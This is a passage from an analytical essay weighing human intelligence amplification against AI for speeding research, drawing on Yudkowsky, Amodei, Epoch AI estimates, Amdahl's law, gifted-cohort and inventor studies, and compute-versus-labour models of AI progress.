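Of the three assumptions, numbers matter least. For most of the story nearly everyone is frozen, and a crew of nine "supergeniuses" runs the planet, with members replaced as they age. Nine people over half a billion years make 4.5 billion person-years, which the present world population accumulates in less than seven months. Nobody expects today's humanity to decode an alien physics and take over another universe in that time, however many people work on it. Each discovery in the story depends on earlier ones, so the crew needs a long succession of years more than it needs many people.

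The scenario also requires millions of successive crews to stick to the same plan and keep it secret for half a billion years. This assumption is separate from those about intelligence, speed and numbers, since IQ tests don't measure whether people would do this. Yudkowsky supports it by making the crews clones who are known to work well together and by adding computer safeguards.

Yudkowsky meant the story to show that a mind can learn far more from a little data than people usually think. On average, one extra binary digit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and he argues that human scientists come nowhere near that limit. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He may be right about the limit, but the humans in his story get their results by having a whole planet work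 for ten years on each frame, so the story is weak evidence about what better thinking alone could achieve. He later separated the issues more carefully. *New report*, an outline of his work on the economics of an intelligence explosion, lists the contrast between faster thought and more thought as a separate topic.

### A country of 50 million geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar image for AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They can also take ten cognitive actions in the time we take one. He asks what a national security adviser should make of this.

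The speed in the image is rather imprecise. Amodei writes that AI systems can run "hundreds of times faster" than people, but he also gives them an advantage of only ten actions to one, and his formal definition of powerful AI gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed. Across that range, 50 million minds do as much thinking as 500 million to 5 billion people.

Removing each assumption in turn shows what it adds. The geniuses would still be alarming if they thought at ordinary speed, since only about a thousand people have won a Nobel Prize since 1901. Fifty million people of average ability who thought ten times faster would roughly match a country somewhat larger than the European Union, a serious but familiar kind of competitor. A single genius thinking ten times faster would do the work of a 40-year career in four years. Ability and numbers therefore account for most of the threat in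 this image, whereas speed accounts for most of it in Yudkowsky's story.

Of the three assumptions, the one about numbers is the most realistic. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company's hardware could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The calculation starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's models produced each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the models' daily output would match that of 80 million workers. The final estimate is lower because, on software tasks, the AI used many more tokens than that to do a day's human work. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

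Capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6-fold in a year, and its *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the industry's, its 7 million AI workers would have become about 32 million a year later. Recent models' performance on Epoch AI's own research tasks gives reason to doubt that these workers would be geniuses.

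A machine's owner can also trade copies for speed. Chips that run ten copies at human speed could, within limits, run one copy ten times faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland assume that an AI as good as the best human researcher would need a fifth of a high-end chip to think at normal speed and about ten chips to think 50 times faster. A human employer can't turn a thousand programmers into one who works a thousand times faster.

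### Many copies of one mind

Many copies of one genius may be less useful than they sound. Groups of people achieve more than individuals partly because their members specialise, and a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would all know the same mathematics and economics. None would know modern database programming, which didn't exist when he was alive, and retraining them would take time and money.

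The usual reply is that copies don't have to stay identical. A copy building a chemical factory can make several more and have one study chemical engineering, another accounting and a third industrial automation. Somebody may already sell a version that has learned accounting. Amodei's definition also allows for groups of copies with extra training for particular tasks. Specialisation would then delay work by perhaps a few years the first time and very little after that, because each trained specialist can be copied too.

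Copies with the same habits of thought could all overlook the same idea, even if they had studied different subjects. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that, for this reason, AI researchers could match any individual person and still do worse than a human group, but they assume that developers have solved the problem. Training several models from scratch in different ways might help, but this weakness seems harder to remove than a lack of specialists. Enhanced people would have less of this weakness because they would have different genes, parents and teachers.

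Even a varied workforce gains less from each new member as it grows. Greenblatt and Lifland compare a company of 4,000 people with one that has 200,000 AI researchers, each equal to the best human and 50 times faster. They use an exponent of 0.3 for the increase in staff, so 50 times as many workers count as 50^0.3, or about 3.2 times as many. They guess that the whole change, with the same total computing power, would make progress about 20 times faster, which is less than the 50-fold increase in speed alone.

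### When thinking is only part of the work

Research also includes waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive and programs to finish running. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which one part gets faster. If a share p of the time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

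speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A ten-month project might consist of six months of thinking and four months of waiting. If thinking becomes ten times faster but the waiting takes just as long, the project takes 4.6 months, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the four months of waiting, so the project could go at most 2.5 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Upper limit |
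|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Extra people help even less. Suppose the project has ten researchers instead of one, but they can divide only half of the thinking among themselves. That half shrinks from three months to 0.3, while the other half still takes three. With the four months of waiting, the project takes 7.3 months, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast.

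Amodei allows for such limits by including the response time of the physical world in his definition. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

The formula assumes a fixed waiting time, but a better researcher may need fewer experiments. If she chose them well enough to cut the waiting from four months to two, but thought no faster than before, the project would take eight months instead of ten, a speed-up of only 1.25. If she also thought ten times faster, the project would take 2.6 months, which is 3.8 times faster than the original and beyond the limit of 2.5 for speed alone. A fast thinker could also remove some of the waiting by using the extra thinking time to plan experiments. How much waiting either kind of improvement could remove depends on the field and can't be calculated from the formula.

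### What enhanced people would gain

Enhanced people would gain ability but almost none of the speed that machines could have. A very able mathematician may solve in an hour what takes a colleague a week, but that advantage varies from problem to problem and disappears for tasks such as reading a long report or sitting through a meeting. No known method would let a person do ten years of thinking in one year. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as saying that digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons.

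Nobody can copy an enhanced person either. A clone would have the same genes but would start as a baby and have to learn everything again. Bostrom notes that a copy of a machine mind starts with all the original's knowledge. A laboratory that trained one excellent artificial researcher could have a thousand by the end of the day if it had enough chips, but raising another excellent human researcher would take about 25 years.

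Amplification can still increase the number of people above a given level without adding people to the population. If the bell curve described the whole world, about 50 million people today would score above 138. Raising everyone's score by 22 points would put those 50 million above 160. In theory, amplification could therefore produce something like Amodei's country of geniuses, at human speed. But nearly every child in the world would have to gain three times what embryo selection now offers, and most of the resulting 50 million people would probably not go into research.

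Chalmers accepts that enhancement could start an intelligence explosion, because enhanced people might discover further enhancements that we couldn't. He mentions genetic, chemical, surgical and educational methods, as well as implants. But he expects any brain with a biological core to be limited in speed and perhaps in architecture. So he suspects that such enhancement is "at best a first stage", after which either people would replace the biological core or someone would design entirely new systems.

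Hutter reaches much the same conclusion about connecting brains to computers. The artificial part could keep improving while the brain stayed as it was, until the brain contributed so little that the person had in effect become software. This assumes engineers can build an artificial part that does the thinking, which no implant does yet.

The length of a generation also makes a biological explosion slow. Suppose each generation could make the next 10 per cent more able. This assumes the proportionality thesis, which claims that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. After ten rounds, ability would be about 2.6 times its starting level. At two years per round, machines would reach that level in 20 years even if they never became faster, while people would take 250 years at 25 years per round. Enhanced researchers who wanted quicker progress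 would therefore have a strong reason to work on machines instead of on enhancing later generations of people.

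## Whether more intelligent people make more discoveries

Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion. The worry about amplification requires a weaker assumption, its second premise, which is that more able people discover more, whatever the subject. Economists and psychologists have a fair amount of evidence about that premise, but much less about the proportionality thesis, which concerns designing minds rather than proving theorems or filing patents.

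### What the thesis claims

In Chalmers's wording, increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". His formal version works for any measurable capacity, such as programming ability. Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount in any system that x could build. Whenever a has more of the capacity than b, the thesis requires that

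G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Chalmers's argument requires that if one programmer is 10 per cent better than another, the best programming system she could build is at least 10 per cent better than the best one he could build. This makes sense only on a scale where "10 per cent better" has a meaning, and IQ isn't one because it ranks people. Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to scales that fit ordinary judgements about intelligence.

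He sees three ways in which the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or it might have little to do with the ability to design things. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains kept halving, they would total only about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

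Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that a limit does matter. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that further work barely improves it. Towell quotes Chollet's post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. The comparison doesn't help much without some estimate of how close people already are to that point.

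Chalmers worries more about diminishing returns. His main reply is that small differences among people seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. But the average person in the 1930s wasn't trying to design a computer. Alonzo Church, who was working on the same problem in logic, published an equivalent answer in 1936, shortly before Turing. Church's version didn't describe a machine, so something would have been lost without Turing, though probably much less than the whole theory of computation.

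On the third possibility, Chalmers accepts that design ability may not correlate with every other ability people care about, but he expects that good designers could still build systems with those abilities.

### Test scores and later research

At the annual International Mathematical Olympiad, teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11, and about 22 per cent of them later earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A difference of one standard deviation, 11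 points, compounds to about a third more publications and nearly 60 per cent more citations.

Scores on the hardest problems predicted later success best. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This ratio is a rough estimate because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal.

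Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" for whatever lets a teenager solve hard problems, including practice, so their results don't separate what embryo selection could change from what a good coach could. They acknowledge that they can't directly test whether a high score itself helps, by giving someone confidence or a place at a better university. Olympiad problems also differ from research because each has a known solution.

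Surroundings made a large difference even among these contestants. Those from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same score. At 2.6 per cent per point, the gap in publications is equivalent to about 13 points, nearly a third of the marks available. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that removing the gaps for all poorer countries would raise the contestants' total publications by 10 per cent and their citations by 17 per cent. Their estimate excludes children in those countries who might have done well at the Olympiad but never heard of it.

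The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. They took the SAT, a university entrance test for 17-year-olds, by age 13, when it was hard enough to tell them apart. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability. More than 25 years later, about 13 per cent of the highest-scoring quarter held a patent, compared with about 5 per cent of the lowest-scoring quarter and 1 per cent of the general population. If the participants were typical of the top 1 per cent on a bell curve, the average IQs of these two quarters would differ by only about 11 points.

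Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. Their results for 579 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning fit this conclusion less well. These people came from two talent searches, and most had estimated IQs of 160 or more. In one group 9 per cent had a patent and in the other 15 per cent, rates not clearly higher than the 13 per cent for the highest quarter of the top 1 per cent. In the same two groups, 4.3 and 7.5 per cent had tenure at research-intensive universities.

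A less selective group did nearly as well on that last measure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows* describes 1,650 people whose mathematical reasoning at about 13 put them in the top 1 per cent. Four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, and the group had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, according to *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a participant's post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. This group had about ten more years to achieve these results than the top 1 in 10,000 did. In addition, many of the top 1 in 10,000 were brilliant with words but only good at mathematics, and such people are less likely to file patents. Higher ability probably still helps at the top, but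 these comparisons don't show how much.

The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. In another group of 563 participants, 160 had published or patented something by the age of 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the field they had succeeded in, and adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18 per cent. If only verbal reasoning improved, a population might therefore write more essays but not produce many more inventions.

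Finland offers a much broader sample, because most young men there take an ability test when they begin military service. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of about 350,000 men with tax and patent records and found 4,754 inventors. Men at the very top of the test for visual and spatial reasoning were five or six times as likely to invent as men in the middle, according to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*. The link remained when the researchers compared brothers close in age, who share most of their upbringing.

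They also estimated that if every man had been in the top tenth for IQ, the chance of becoming an inventor would have risen by 183 per cent. On a bell curve, moving everyone into the top tenth means an average gain of about 26 IQ points. The same change would have raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 86 per cent and left the chance of becoming a lawyer unchanged. Giving every man a father in the top tenth for income would have produced only about 30 per cent more inventors.

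Estimates of IQ's relative importance depend on what else the model includes. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the 2017 paper as attributing 66 per cent of the variation its model captures to IQ and 16 per cent to parental education. *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a preliminary draft by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), attributed only 16.8 per cent to IQ and 81.7 per cent to the inventor's own education. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because more able men are more likely to finish a science degree, and a model that includes the degree counts part of ability's effect as an effect of education. Both percentages are shares of the variation the model explains, which may be a small part of why some men invent and others don't.

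Parents influence whether their children become inventors through more than their genes. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2022) studied 1.45 million Finns and found that a parent's master's degree had a large causal effect on the child's chance of inventing. To estimate this effect, they relied on the fact that parents who lived nearer a university were more likely to have a master's degree.

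All of these studies follow individuals. The Finnish calculation in particular assumes that if every man were in the top tenth, each would be as likely to invent something as men in the top tenth are now, when they compete with few people like themselves.

### When scientists arrive or disappear

Economists have studied what happens to a whole field when an event suddenly adds or removes able people. In April 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome officials, including nearly a fifth of the mathematicians at German universities. Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre for mathematics, lost more than half its mathematics faculty, while some other departments lost nobody.

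The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost people with those that didn't. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a mathematics department lowered a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained as professors published about as much as before, even when they lost very eminent colleagues from their own department.

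His later paper, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Allied bombing that destroyed 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists lowered output the most, largely because they attracted other good scientists.

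Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared the émigrés' fields of chemistry with those of German chemists who stayed behind. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields. Most of the additional increase came from new researchers entering those fields, since established American inventors became no more productive.

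Sixty years later, the collapse of the Soviet Union had a different effect. More than 300 Soviet mathematicians, many of them excellent, moved to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers then published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

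The number of openings probably explains much of the contrast. A chemical company in the 1930s could hire another chemist if the work was profitable, and one firm's patent on a dye did not stop another from patenting a different dye. In the 1990s, American universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians, and leading journals had limited space. A Soviet mathematician who got a post usually filled one that would otherwise have gone to an American. Novelty explains the contrast less well, since the Soviet mathematicians also brought methods that few Americans knew. Some of the contrast may come from how output is measured. If journals print about as many papers as before but can choose better ones, a count of papers will miss the improvement.

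The presence of able people can also keep others out of a field. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. But in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more in the star's field. These scientists' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some people with good ideas seem to have stayed away from a field while one person dominated it.

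The effect of amplification would therefore depend largely on whether research added posts for the additional talent. Suppose a field has 1,000 posts, and 100 researchers arrive who are each 50 per cent more productive than the present ones. If the field creates 100 new posts, its output rises by 15 per cent. If the newcomers replace 100 existing researchers, it rises by 5 per cent. Selected children would reach the job market over many years, so universities and companies would have more time to adjust than American mathematicians had in 1992.

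### Chollet's objection

Chollet made the best-known case against large returns to intelligence in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that if the brain mattered most, people with very high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and gain exceptional control over their circumstances, but in practice they don't. Mind Matters (2018) cited a passage in which he said he saw no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than one with an IQ of 130. His examples included the physicist Richard Feynman and the biologist James Watson, who both reportedly scored in the 120s.

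A few famous names can't settle this, because moderately high scores are much more common than very high ones. On a bell curve, about 190 times as many people score between 120 and 135 as above 150. Even if each person scoring above 150 were 50 times as likely to make a great discovery, nearly four fifths of the great discoverers in these two groups would come from the lower one. Feynman's score also came from a single school test that may have measured mathematical talent poorly.

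Researchers have tried to find a level above which ability stops mattering, but according to *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, they have proposed almost as many thresholds as there are studies. As *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains, sceptics also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed about 1,500 gifted Californian children starting in the 1920s. None of the children won a Nobel Prize, while two boys he had tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. But Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably have none even if its members were a hundred times as likely as other people to win one.

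Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that ability depends on surroundings. He notes that a highly gifted person 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. The Olympiad data support him, and the Finnish data partly do. The Finnish researchers estimated how much having a rich father instead of a poor one raised a man's chance of inventing, and the increase was more than three times as large for a man with a top IQ as for one with an average IQ. So good surroundings help abler people more, which doesn't suggest that ability is unimportant and is a reason to improve both ability and surroundings.

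Chollet goes further and claims that our environment, rather than our brains, now limits us. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, in which case brains must be limiting it now. This fairly answers Chollet's claim as worded, but it concerns only the speed of thought. A researcher who thinks better but no faster might gain much more or much less.

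Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a chess game that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet in 1999 against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on a forum with help from strong young players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concludes that people often don't combine their thinking very efficiently, so one person who is somewhat more talented and practised can beat a crowd. But a crowd playing chess has to agree on one move at a time, while scientists can follow many ideas at once and keep whichever works.

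### When ideas get harder to find

Even if abler people do discover more, each discovery may leave harder ones for the next person. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but by the 2010s, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and the economy has kept growing only because the country has put ever more people and money into research.

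Extra ability is still useful, but it speeds up growth only temporarily. If research needs twice the effort every 13 years to sustain the same growth, doubling the effort today is like having the research staff of 13 years from now. Growth would speed up for a while, then fall back towards its old rate as the remaining ideas became harder to find. In the long run, the economy would be about 13 years ahead of where it would have been. If amplification made every researcher ten times as productive, the lead would be about 43 years. These estimates assume that research effort would have kept growing on trend anyway, and that research productivity declines because people use up the easier ideas.

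Productivity might also have fallen partly because research expanded and took in less able people. Bloom and colleagues try to adjust for this by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a well-paid scientist counts as more than one researcher. But wages are a rough guide to scientific ability. If less able recruits explain some of the decline, a more able population would gain more than these calculations imply.

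Chollet similarly argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous 50 years, and that science makes steady, linear progress despite its growing resources. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but attributes the lack of acceleration to bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single unified mind. Bureaucracy could still slow down a population of enhanced people, because they would have to apply for grants as researchers do now.

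### Returns on cognitive investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already recast the thesis as a question about investment, asking how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, and k had to exceed 1 for the reaction to sustain itself. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky stresses that he doesn't mean minds behave like uranium.

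With k below 1, progress would fizzle out. In the version he describes, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more effort, so millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one. If that rule held strictly, going from a thousand von Neumanns to a million would only double the output. With k slightly above 1, growth would be like that of the world economy, where new inventions pay for further research. With k well above 1, growth would be explosive.

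Yudkowsky argues for the last of these in the case of machines. He says people haven't been able to use the wealth they gained from farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could use its gains to improve itself. He adds that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving a brain doesn't become exponentially harder.

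The first argument would partly apply to people if embryo selection or gene editing worked well, because they too could invest in better brains, though each round would take a generation. The second argument supports amplification more weakly because it concerns changes over millions of years, including a brain that roughly doubled in size after early *Homo erectus*. It can't show whether an extra 30 IQ points would make someone much better at designing anything. Yudkowsky himself presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

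### Beyond the human range

Strong amplification of an average person would produce someone with an IQ of about 130 to 150, and researchers have followed thousands of people in that range through their careers. Their findings therefore cover much of what amplification might do for individuals, and give good reason to expect more discoveries from them. But nobody has studied people beyond the present human range, so there is no such evidence about a child of very able parents who gains another 50 points, let alone someone with the IQ of 205 that Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

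The patent figures from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth illustrate how little anyone can infer about that region. The share of patent holders rose from about 5 to 13 per cent over roughly 11 IQ points. If it kept rising in a straight line, another 30 points would bring it to about 36 per cent. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. If the results for the top 1 in 10,000 are typical, the share may already have levelled off. The Study's next survey of its oldest participants begins in January 2027, according to its *Study Updates* (2026). It should show how their careers turned out, but it won't add new participants.

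The evidence also doesn't cover a society in which such ability is common, because people get professorships partly by being better than the other applicants.

Yudkowsky is right that the limits of human minds needn't apply to all minds. In his reply to Chollet, he argues that even Einstein can't have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If a new mechanism needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on. So human geniuses are variations on a single design, and a machine could have a different one. But embryo selection chooses among variants that people already carry, so it would probably produce more and better minds of the same design.

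## Whether more intelligent researchers would speed up AI

Better researchers would almost certainly speed up AI, though probably by much less than the researchers improved. They would still share the same chips and wait for the same experiments to finish. The worry's third premise is that ability limits AI research more than computing power, money or time does, but most available evidence suggests that computing power limits it more. That could change if more capable researchers learned much more from each experiment, but nobody has measured whether they would.

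### What AI progress is made from

A company can improve its AI models by using more chips or by finding algorithms that get more out of the chips it has. Amplification would mainly affect the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years.

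Researchers find such algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them, and the testing uses most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest went on final training runs. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

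AI progress also depends on data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly made up for this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology checking an answer often requires a laboratory experiment.

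Research also takes time, because one experiment often has to finish before anyone knows what to try next, and a large training run can last three months or more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. AI researchers couldn't avoid the delay by trying everything at once either. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, a device that stored every combination would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

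### How thinking and computing power combine

Economists often use this formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

progress = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their quality. K is the computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. L, K and the pace of progress are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, a company that is short of chips can make up for it with enough research labour. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much the other grows. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a).

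Suppose a is 0.5 and researchers become ten times better while computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| σ | Labour 10× better | Labour 100× better | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | none |
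| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in the second row, where ρ is −0.2 and an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The article's author, Tom Davidson, believes that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than estimates of ρ from other industries imply. He quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself.

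The value of σ matters a great deal if researchers become a hundred times better, but hardly at all if the improvement is small. If researchers became 50 per cent better, for example, progress would speed up by 20 per cent with a σ of 0.5 and by 24 per cent with a σ of 2. For gains of the size that amplification might bring, the weight on labour matters more than σ.

A company that spends sensibly will spend most on whatever contributes most, so its budget is a rough guide to the weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing power and one third on researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster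 with ten times the computing power. If σ is 1, that means a weight of 0.7 on computing power, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Labour would have the remaining 0.3, so researchers who were ten times better would double the pace, and researchers who were 50 per cent better would raise it by about 13 per cent. The 0.7 is close to Ho and Whitfill's two thirds, but this may be luck, since both numbers are guesses.

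### Attempts to estimate σ

The only estimate of σ based on AI companies' own choices is in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that when chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy more chips per employee, and that the size of this shift shows how well chips replace people. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total.

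Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which would mean that thinking replaces computing power easily. But companies' models have also grown enormously, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized model takes far more chips than it used to. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company could run, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

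The data have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing as its final training runs, although different definitions probably explain some of the gap between the two ratios. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong one would not affect the results, because a constant error drops out of the calculation. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of full-sized experiments in the model meant to test whether that number matters, and it puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation. The result near zero may partly be an artefact of this.

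The higher estimate is uncertain too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way. In later work with Cunningham and colleagues, both call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see how much each team achieves. That would be expensive. Using AI agents as the workers would be cheaper, and asking research managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still.

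Another problem for amplification is that Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally able. An AI company can hire more people when labour is cheap, but it can't hire a thousand people who are twice as able as its best scientist. The data therefore don't show what such people would do with the chips.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that AI had replaced each person at their company with 30 copies that thought 30 times faster, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. The copies would run on extra chips, and the computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

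Most of the five said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One pointed out that experiments were already waiting for chips. Their estimates of the overall speed-up range from about 2 to 20 times, far below 900. The interviewers also asked how much better-designed experiments, or smaller ones wherever possible, would speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
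|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | a boost, but less than fixing all bugs | more than fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
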